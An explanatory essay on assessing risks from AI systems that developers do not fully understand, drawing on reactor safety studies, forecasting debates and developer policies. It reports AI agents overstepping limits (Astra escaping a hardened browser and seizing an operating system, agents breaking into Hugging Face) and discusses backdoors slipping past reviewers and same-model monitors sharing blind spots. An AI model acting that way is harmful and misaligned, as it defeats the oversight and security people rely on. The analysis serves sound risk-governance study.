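# Assessing the risks of AI systems that their developers do not fully understand

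## What a risk assessment is and why poorly understood systems make it hard

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of what harm a system could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and how sure the assessor is of the answer. Engineers write them for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now write them too, but they cannot fully explain how their systems work or predict everything the systems will do. This makes assessment harder, because most of the methods they borrow were developed for machines whose builders could do both.

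### The basic terms

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent access to its code. The agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) connected to tools that let it open and edit files, run tests and push the changes to the live service without a person typing each command.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case an agent with permission to alter software that other people depend on. Harm is the resulting damage, such as stolen customer records or a hospital booking system that goes down for a day. Risk combines likelihood, which is how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses, and severity, which is how bad the harm would be.

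Standards bodies define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions. The general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. That definition also suits the code agent better, because under the general one a slow month for new features is a risk in the same sense as a leak of medical records.

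The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an assessment of nuclear accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published, uses this form:

risk (harm per year) = frequency (events per year) × magnitude (harm per event)

Its worked example is car accidents. Americans had about 15 million of them in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone. That makes 50,000 deaths a year, which in a population of 200 million is a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 4,000 per person.

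In an example with invented numbers, the agent makes 100,000 code changes a year, and one change in 50,000 opens a security hole that an attacker finds and uses, at a cost of $3 million each time. The company should expect two break-ins and a loss of $6 million a year. It can count code changes in its logs, but it has no records from which to estimate the one-in-50,000 rate.

Multiplying likelihood by consequence also hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. An average loss of $6 million a year could mean two ordinary break-ins a year or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $6 billion disaster, and few managers would treat those alike. Careful assessors therefore keep likelihood and consequence separate. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history of the 1975 study, gives the three questions that John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan proposed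 in 1981 as a definition of risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

For an AI system, the answers depend on capability, propensity and safeguards together. Capability is what the system can do, in this case whether the agent could write a backdoor (a hidden way into the software) that a reviewer would miss. Propensity is what it tends to do, in this case how often it would write such a backdoor, in ordinary work or when a malicious user asks. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit the harm, such as human review of each change, narrow permissions, or a quick way to undo a bad update.

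The three depend on each other, so scoring them separately and multiplying the scores quickly goes wrong. A reviewer who catches clumsy backdoors may miss skilful ones, so the same review process is a weaker safeguard against a more capable agent. Low capability does not make a system safe either, because an inept agent can wipe a database by accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment method that examines competence and incompetence separately because each creates its own hazards.

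### How engineers assessed a reactor

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the likelihood of a serious reactor accident. He could not get the estimate by counting past accidents, because US plants of the relevant type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and no core had melted. His team instead built the estimate up from smaller pieces. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

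The engineers started from the physics. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and the fuel melts only if cooling fails or heat builds up faster than the plant can remove it. They then worked through the designs of two real plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and wrote out thousands of sequences in which, for example, a pipe breaks and then the emergency cooling fails to start. They used diagrams called event trees and fault trees, which are still in use. For the individual links in these sequences, they had failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, and error rates for operators and maintenance crews.

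Putting the links together, the team estimated the chance of core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year with 100 reactors running. They then combined possible releases with weather records and census figures, 140,000 combinations in all, to estimate deaths. They put the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people at 1 in 3 million per plant per year, and the chance of one that kills a thousand or more at 1 in 100 million.

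The calculation used known parts, the known ways they could fail, and records of how often they had failed. NRC noted that when probabilities are this small, an error of a factor of ten can often be tolerable. The team could also check its calculated failure rates against measured rates for whole systems, where those existed, and the two were close.

The study had weaknesses that recur in a worse form with AI. Rasmussen's team called shared-cause failures the most uncertain part of the study. In these failures, one cause disables several safeguards, as when the same crew maintains both backup pumps badly. In the 1960s, as Bartel recounts, a contractor had put the chance of a catastrophic accident as low as 10⁻¹⁶ per year, which implies a wait of some 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Commission blamed this absurd result on uncertainty about shared causes. Rasmussen's team also found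 no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage, and could not cover it completely. They declined to project their results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, because they expected later designs to be safer.

Seven outside experts led by the physicist Hal Lewis reviewed the study and reported in September 1978. They praised the method but found that Rasmussen's team had underestimated the uncertainties "by a good deal", as Robert Budnitz, one of the seven, later put it. They also found that the executive summary claimed more than the work could support. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate.

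Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had singled out this type of accident as more important than people thought, at a time when most safety work focused on large pipe breaks. They had not foreseen the exact sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and switched off pumps that they needed. Forty years later, Budnitz judged that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Judging by this record, the study's account of how accidents happen held up better than the confidence with which its summary presented the numbers.

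### What is missing for a trained network

A neural network, the kind of program inside the code agent, is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs score well. Engineers choose the training data, the scoring and the overall layout, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. An engineer can see from a reactor's drawings which pump backs up which, but nobody has a comparable description of the code agent. Its billions of weights are unlabelled, and researchers can explain only fragments of what some networks compute.

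Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, give this opacity as one reason the reactor method fits AI poorly without major changes. Another reason is that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error. Unlike a broken pump, which stops pumping, a bad code change can look tidy, pass every test and go unnoticed in the product for a year.

The agent also has a wider range of uses than a reactor, which makes steam, because it does whatever people ask of it in words, with whatever tools they connect. An assessor should set out a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for systems whose abilities vary with the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Suppose the company approves its agent for fixing bugs,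 and three months later someone connects it to the payroll system. The company is then using a different system from the one it approved. Misuse also brings back the problem of sabotage, which an assessor cannot set aside here because deliberate attacks with AI's help are one of people's main worries.

Risk assessors also have few records of AI failures. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with medicines. A regulator who fears that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, but has to find out how often the drug causes it at a given dose. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make such counts possible. Many of the potential harms from frontier AI have never happened, and nobody has yet described some of them.

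The available track record goes out of date quickly because developers replace their models within months. Unlike fitting a better valve to a machine, training a new model can change its behaviour anywhere. Last year's incident log is therefore evidence about this year's agent, but nobody can say how much it should count. Using copies of the same model creates another problem. If the company runs 500 copies of the agent and uses another copy to review their work, the reviewer has the same weights and probably the same blind spots, so the agents and their reviewer can fail together, like the badly maintained pair of pumps.

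Someone assessing an AI agent has one advantage over Rasmussen, who could not run repeated trials of a reactor meltdown. The company can copy its code into a sealed-off environment and run the agent there ten thousand times. This produces a failure record of sorts, but only for the test conditions.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Suppose that in those 10,000 runs the agent wrongly deletes a file 12 times. Some of the remaining doubt is due to chance variation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same task can turn out differently each time, and the next 10,000 runs might give 9 deletions or 15. More runs make the estimate of the rate more precise, but the outcome of each run will still vary.

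The rest of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. The assessor does not know whether the rate stays the same when the code base is ten times larger, or when the agent holds the passwords to the live service. These questions have answers, but repeating the same test will not provide them. Confusing ignorance with chance variation makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because a narrow margin of error from a large number of runs accounts only for chance variation.

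In economics, Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) draws a related distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. By that standard, much of what AI developers call risk is uncertainty. The deletion rate in a fixed test is risk in Knight's sense. The chance that a criminal group bribes an employee to misdirect the agent is uncertainty, because the event is easy to describe but has no known frequency. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI poses a further problem, because people cannot even list all the relevant events. Without such a list, it is hard to say which events the probabilities would describe.

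Planners use a broader term, deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. For AI, the main difficulties are the probabilities and the incomplete list of outcomes. The term also adds the element of disagreement. Two security engineers can read the same test logs and put the chance of a serious breach this year at 1 in 10 and at 1 in 10,000 because they have different pictures of what the network is doing, and no measurement now available would settle it. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel consider such uncertainties more important than chance variation, and harder to handle. Any real assessment of the code agent contains some of each, and readers need to know which parts of the final number depend on which kind of uncertainty.

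### Who makes the assessments, and what depends on them

Developers do most risk assessment themselves, under policies they wrote. Sixteen of them signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks for when and how they assess their systems. Outside evaluators, including private research groups and government institutes, test some systems independently. Regulators increasingly ask for assessments but leave the method open. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the phrase and that experts do not agree on what it means.

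A risk assessment informs decisions about whether to train a system, use it internally, release it, and keep it running. Before training, there is no system to test, so the assessor has only the plans and the previous model to go on. Internal use may give a code agent access to the developer's own software, including the software meant to control the agent. Release gives the system to customers whose tools and purposes the developer cannot foresee. Once the system is running, the developer has to reconsider whether to keep it running after every incident and every new connection. An assessment made for one of these decisions does not carry over to the next, because the system's capability, propensity and safeguards may all have changed.

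General risk standards share a rough order of work, which Ziosi and colleagues summarise as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For a system that nobody fully understands, the assessment itself breaks down into these steps:

1. Decide whether a risk estimate is worth making at all, given how weak its basis may be.
2. Fix the level of risk that would be acceptable, before any test results come in.
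3. Trace the pathways by which the system could lead to specific harms.
4. Run evaluations, and work out what their results do and do not show.
5. Turn the results into bounds on probability.
6. Ask experts for their judgement where the data run out.
7. State the conclusion and how sure it is, then revise it when events contradict it.
8. Put the whole assessment before independent reviewers and, where the law requires it, regulators.

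## Whether to assess at all: the case against risk estimates and the replies

Some critics would stop at the first step on that list. One group thinks nobody can estimate the largest risks from AI well enough for governments to act on the result. Another thinks risk assessments lend respectability to systems that companies should not build. If either group is right, the remaining steps are wasted effort or even harmful.

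### The case against extinction probabilities

The first objection comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object only to governments basing policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They do not mind such forecasts as research, and they acknowledge that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

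Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A rule against releasing AI models openly, for example, would disadvantage everyone who stands to gain from open models, and they can fairly ask where the risk estimate behind the rule came from. Narayanan and Kapoor then look for a basis for such estimates in past cases, theory and forecasters' records, and find none.

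An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for cars a different reasonable choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. The forecast depends mostly on whether anyone can build a superintelligent system and whether they would lose control of it, and none of these cases answers either question.

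A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory or data linking the way a company trains a model to human extinction.

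That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasting specialists' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. Public figures' estimates are no closer together. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Hinton calls such numbers a wild guess.

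Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate the probability of rare events. Forecasters F and G each answer a long series of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G rates a one-in-a-million event as a one-in-a-hundred event. G is badly wrong about the rare events that matter here, but G's overall score is barely worse than F's, because few questions fall in that range and each error changes the score very little.

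If G's floor is ε, F's average advantage per question is about ε² under logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and about ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Luck moves individual scores far more than that, and averaging over N questions reduces its effect only in proportion to 1/√N. Telling F from G therefore takes around 1/ε⁴ questions under logarithmic scoring and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. If ε is 0.01, that means a hundred million questions with logarithmic scoring and a trillion with the Brier score.

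These totals assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and the total for the logarithmic rule falls to about 100,000 by a rough calculation. No forecaster has a record that long on questions about AI catastrophe, so the objection still holds.

The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Logarithmic scoring infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. Readers may also not know how to interpret the resulting estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a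 thousand times lower.

Defenders of forecasting have a partial answer, which is that an event can be unusual, as every war is, and still allow a useful forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was useful because people could watch the probability change. However, the question had many rough precedents and an answer within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. The example therefore lends little support to estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100.

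A reader commenting under the essay points to a weaker part of its argument. If nobody knows the risk, how can the essay claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? That claim needs evidence just as the 10% estimate does. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they argue that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. A reader can accept that principle without learning anything about how dangerous AI is.

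### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do instead

In 2024 they recommended policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also wanted forecasters to work on nearer-term questions that are easier to check, such as the economic effects of AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, asks policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. It calls these "no regret" policies. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting, and more research on how criminals actually use AI. The aim is resilience, meaning that society can absorb a shock and limit the damage wherever it comes from.

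People with very different forecasts about AI can agree on much near-term policy. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports substantial agreement between those who see AI as a normal technology and the camp behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

Some measures in the 2025 essay fail its own test. Open model releases and wide access to AI for defenders would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them anyway, cautiously, while preparing to change course. That position is reasonable, but anyone who holds it must think that superintelligence is unlikely in the near future, or at least that warning would come in time. Their recommendation therefore depends on an estimate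 of the risk, even though they give no number.

Their later writing makes more of these judgements explicit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but says a measure needs stronger justification when it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what criminals do, or bypasses normal law-making. Its example is the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. The courts and the executive eventually undid those restrictions, and online banking and commerce now rely on encryption. The essay argues that limiting access to AI would gain only a few months, because openly available models follow the best ones so closely.

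In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a conference talk from July, Narayanan says his and Kapoor's framework holds unless and until a discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. By September he was calling a fully closed cycle of this kind a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds of computing power or harm. He thinks human control could break down at that point. He has therefore described how harm could come about and judged it serious enough to regulate, which is a qualitative risk assessment. The 2024 essay against extinction probabilities is still on Narayanan and Kapoor's list of foundational essays, *At a glance*, so they have not withdrawn its argument. The two positions are compatible because the essay objects to numbers that nobody can justify.

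### The objection that assessments lend false legitimacy

Critics on the opposite side reject risk estimates because they think the risks are too high for anyone to be building such systems. They argue that a long risk report makes a company look responsible, and gives regulators and investors something to point to, even if no finding would have stopped the project. They also argue that it shifts public debate from whether anyone should build the system to whether the chance of disaster is nearer 1% or 2%, so the company no longer has to defend its decision to build, which is what mattered to it.

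A study published in November 2026 shows why people worry. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Anthropic had commissioned the study, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic had redacted what METR called its most useful evidence. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR called its conclusion substantially uncertain, and readers could not check it against the redacted evidence.

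Salvaggio's doubts are about that study and are not a case against assessment in general. Secrecy and commercial interest would distort an unwritten judgement at least as much, and outsiders would have less to criticise. But the objection does show that an assessment should be designed so that its findings can affect the company's decision. If the company will go ahead whatever the assessment finds, the assessment is publicity, and it may be worse than no assessment because it draws outsiders' attention away from the decision itself.

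### The reply: a decision needs a judgement of risk

The main reply to both objections has three premises:

1. Someone will make a decision. The company will connect its code agent to the live service or keep it away, and a government will restrict such agents or leave them alone. Waiting is also a decision.
2. Each option carries an implied judgement of risk. Whoever connects the agent acts as if the chance of serious harm were small enough to be worth the benefit, and whoever holds it back acts as if it were too large.
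3. Refusing to assess leaves that judgement unstated, so nobody can check it against evidence or notice when it has gone out of date.

Deciding without a risk assessment still involves a judgement about the risk, so the decision-maker should write down that judgement and the reasons for it.

The second premise has exceptions. A government might refuse to restrict AI, however high the risk, because it believes it has no right to. A company might hold back an agent because a contract forbids its use. But few people apply such rules at every level of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more justification the more intrusive a measure is, and nobody can tell whether a measure has enough justification without some idea of the harm it prevents.

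One objection to the third premise is that a written number can make things worse. People may mistake a guess for a measurement, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, and later forecasters may just adjust the published figure a little. A judgement in words avoids some of this, but readers interpret words differently. If one takes "negligible" to mean one in a million and another one in a hundred, they can approve the same document while disagreeing about the decision. A range with its basis stated is usually a better compromise.

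Even if all three premises hold, the argument proves less than its supporters sometimes want. Choosing an option implies only that the risk lies above or below some level, so the argument does not show that anyone needs a single number. It also does not show that the estimate will be good, because writing down a foolish judgement only lets other people see that it is foolish.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to estimates of the risk of human extinction have much less force against estimates for the company's code agent. To forecast how often the agent will damage customer records in the next six months, the company can use logs from earlier agents, which are an imperfect but relevant reference class. The company also knows which passwords the agent holds, so an engineer can work out some things the agent cannot do. By the end of the six months, the company will learn how good the forecast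 was. The objections regain their force as the company moves from estimating the risk of lost files to estimating the risk of a single catastrophic breach that has never happened.

Insurers already deal with part of that problem. Carpenter and colleagues cite a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind direction. Nobody has set off such a bomb there, but the programme gets useful answers because it asks insurers to estimate the loss without estimating how likely the attack is. The paper proposes having one team write similarly detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimate both the losses and the probabilities. The losses should be easier to estimate. The probabilities would still be judgements without a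 record behind them, so the case against extinction forecasts applies to them too.

### Stopping, and the burden of proof

If nobody understands a system, the simplest response is not to build it. This position is coherent and needs no precise estimate, but it does need a judgement about the risk. An essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. It argues that extinction could be more likely than not, and that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Both claims are assessments of risk, and the second compares the ban with its alternatives.

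A ban also does harm, for example to patients who go without a medicine because research stopped, and this must be weighed against the risk the ban removes. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written after the METR study, an OpenAI employee speaking for himself supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. But he fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine, and he counts damage to economic growth and national security among the harms. His employer has an obvious interest in the question, but that is not a reason to ignore these harms.

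Stuart Russell, who has worked on AI for more than 40 years, writes in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that people do not yet know how to control artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches human ability across the board. Achieving it without knowing how to control it, he writes, would present catastrophic risks. He concludes that the burden should be on developers to make a rigorous demonstration to regulators. Under that rule, if a developer says that the science does not yet allow such a demonstration, the regulator should refuse permission rather than grant an exemption. Similarly, a building's owner who cannot show that the structure is sound may not open it, even if the structural analysis is difficult.

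Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, describes the problem of control as keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves. He wants the rule because if people lose that power once, they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

Russell and Narayanan and Kapoor thus draw opposite conclusions from the same ignorance. He would have the developer wait until it can justify going ahead, and they would have the government wait until it can justify a restriction. Ignorance alone cannot decide between them. The choice depends on which error would be worse and how hard it would be to undo, and also on how much weight one gives to people's freedom to build things. (Where the law already places the burden is a separate question.)

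Moving the burden to the developer does not remove the need for assessment either. The developer still has to prepare an assessment, and the regulator has to judge it against some standard. If that standard were certainty, no aircraft would ever have been allowed to fly. Russell recognises this, and told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

His rule belongs to a family of precautionary rules, under which a decision-maker avoids possible disasters without waiting for good probabilities. The simplest is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of connecting the company's agent now is a ruinous breach, and the worst outcome of delaying is a month of lost work, so the company delays. This rule works well when the harm is permanent and delaying loses little. It also gives developers a reason to produce evidence,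 since they have to wait until they have some.

The same rule gives that answer even if the chance of the breach is one in a billion, because it ignores likelihood. Applied consistently, it would forbid nearly everything. It gives no answer when both options could end in disaster, as they might if stopping one developer let a more careless one take the lead. In practice, people apply precaution only to dangers they find credible, and deciding which dangers are credible is already a rough assessment.

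Robust policies avoid some of these difficulties because they do acceptably well under many estimates. LawAI, a legal research organisation, makes a similar case for "optionality", favouring policies that suit a broad range of scenarios while AI's future capabilities remain deeply uncertain. For the company, frequent backups and a quick way to undo a bad change are worth having whether the agent deletes one file a year or a thousand. Where such measures exist, arguing over the exact risk first is a poor use of time. But someone still has to judge how wide the range of estimates is, and having backups does not settle whether the company should connect the agent.

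### How much precision a decision needs

A break-even calculation can show whether the estimate is good enough for that choice. Suppose that waiting a month costs 1 unit and removes the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 10,000 units. If a unit is $100,000, the catastrophe is a billion-dollar breach. With p as the probability of catastrophe if the company goes ahead now, delay pays on average when

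p × 10,000 > 1, which means p > 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the company's engineers cannot agree on p but all place it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Going ahead then has an expected loss of between 10 and 1,000 units, against 1 unit for waiting, so the engineers should all vote for delay even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of a hundred. If their range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 instead, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 100 units, and either option could have the lower expected loss. The company then needs to find out only whether p is above or below 1 in 10,000, because any further precision would not change the decision.

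Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes if policymakers believe a risk is 1% when it is really 0.01%. With these costs, 0.01% is the break-even point and 1% is a hundred times that.

The calculation also shows where else people can disagree. Delay seldom removes all of a risk. If it removes only a fraction r, it pays when p × r × 10,000 is greater than its cost, and the clear answer can disappear:

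| Range for p | Share of risk that delay removes | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | all | 1 | 10 to 1,000 | delay |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | all | 1 | 0.1 to 100 | unsettled |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | one-twentieth | 1 | 0.5 to 50 | unsettled |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | all | 50 | 10 to 1,000 | unsettled |

Another reader commenting on the 2024 essay argues that policymakers need to know how much an intervention changes the risk, and that they cannot tell from a bare probability of doom what people are doing to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting access would make AI risks worse in the long run. In the formula, that makes r negative, so no value of p would justify the restriction. Someone who wants a ban thinks r is close to 1, and could agree with them on the probability of catastrophe but still disagree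 about what to do.

The method also depends on the range containing the true probability. A group whose members share a blind spot can agree on a narrow range that excludes it. The engineers' vote for delay is therefore only as sound as their reasons for ruling out probabilities below 1 in 10,000. Because the method uses averages, a company that would not survive the breach has reason to delay even at probabilities below the break-even point.

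## Setting the criteria for acceptable risk before testing, and keeping them fixed

With the invented costs in the break-even calculation, the chance of catastrophe has to be below 1 in 10,000 for the company to accept the risk from its code agent. That figure is an acceptance criterion, a level of risk, or a measurable stand-in for it, at which a decision-maker agrees to go ahead. The company should write it down before anyone tests the agent, because once the results are in, everyone involved knows which criterion would let the launch proceed. Even an honest manager who sees the agent open a security hole in 3 of 200 trial tasks will find reasons why 3 is tolerable, and might have found reasons for 6.

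### What to write down before the results arrive

The company first decides which harms count, because nobody tests for a harm that is not on the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding what safeguards its models need, covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from this edition because it thought the risks did not fit that definition of harm. Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI must still do its part even if persuasion needs a response from society as a whole. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does have a risk tier for harmful manipulation, a closely related harm.

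The company next chooses whether to set its criteria for absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the harm the system could cause, and marginal risk is what it adds to the risk that already exists. If criminals can already download an equally skilled code agent, the company's own agent may have a large absolute risk but a small marginal one. Marginal risk suits a single company's decision, since holding back a system does little good if an equivalent is easily available. But it also depends on competitors' actions, which the company does not control.

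A criterion can limit the risk of the harm itself, such as by requiring that the chance of a billion-dollar breach this year stay under 1 in 10,000. The company cares about this risk, but no test measures it. The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, the company might decide that the agent must not get a backdoor past the company's reviewers in more than 1 of 100 attempts. Engineers can test this, but someone then has to argue, perhaps wrongly, that an agent below the threshold keeps the chance of a breach under 1 in 10,000. OpenAI uses two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

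Such a stand-in needs a safety margin, because testers will miss some of what the agent can do, and the agent may improve before the next test. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users will later get from it. Anthropic quantified the margin in its first policy, in 2023. The policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and a warning line set a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, which left a factor of 1.5 to spare.

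Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) adds in its public record of policy versions that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. The explanation is candid, but not knowing the right margin is normally a reason to make it larger, and an informal estimate can shrink without anyone noticing.

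The company also has to decide what result would count as failure: how many backdoors, in how many attempts, by testers with which tools. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, and its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence. Some judgement is unavoidable when the tests are imperfect. Under a sensible rule, the panel could overrule a pass freely, but could overrule a fail only if someone outside the project agreed that the test was broken.

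The last thing to write down is what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Developers tend to neglect this outcome, although they should expect it most often.

### When the evidence is inconclusive: OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI faced that outcome in August 2026. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

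The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group three options at this point: declare the threshold crossed, declare it not crossed, or ask for deeper research. It sets no default for how to handle the model during that research. OpenAI chose to be cautious, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for release, while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

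On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. Experts had watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI lost a few weeks by treating the threshold as crossed while this was still in doubt, but the decision turned out to be right. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

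The episode also shows that the Critical definition can be read in more than one way. In July, agents built on a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) quoted a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who both thought that this model already met the definition. Johnson pointed out that it had worked alone over a weekend and chained several zero-days together. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models. One break-in is arguably too few to meet the first condition, which refers to "many" critical systems, but arguably enough to meet the second. OpenAI should have decided how to interpret the definition before it had a model that might meet it.

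In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that one of its models would give little help to someone building a biological or chemical weapon, so it switched on a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky calls this long period, when Anthropic could show neither that the model was safe nor that it was dangerous, a grey zone.

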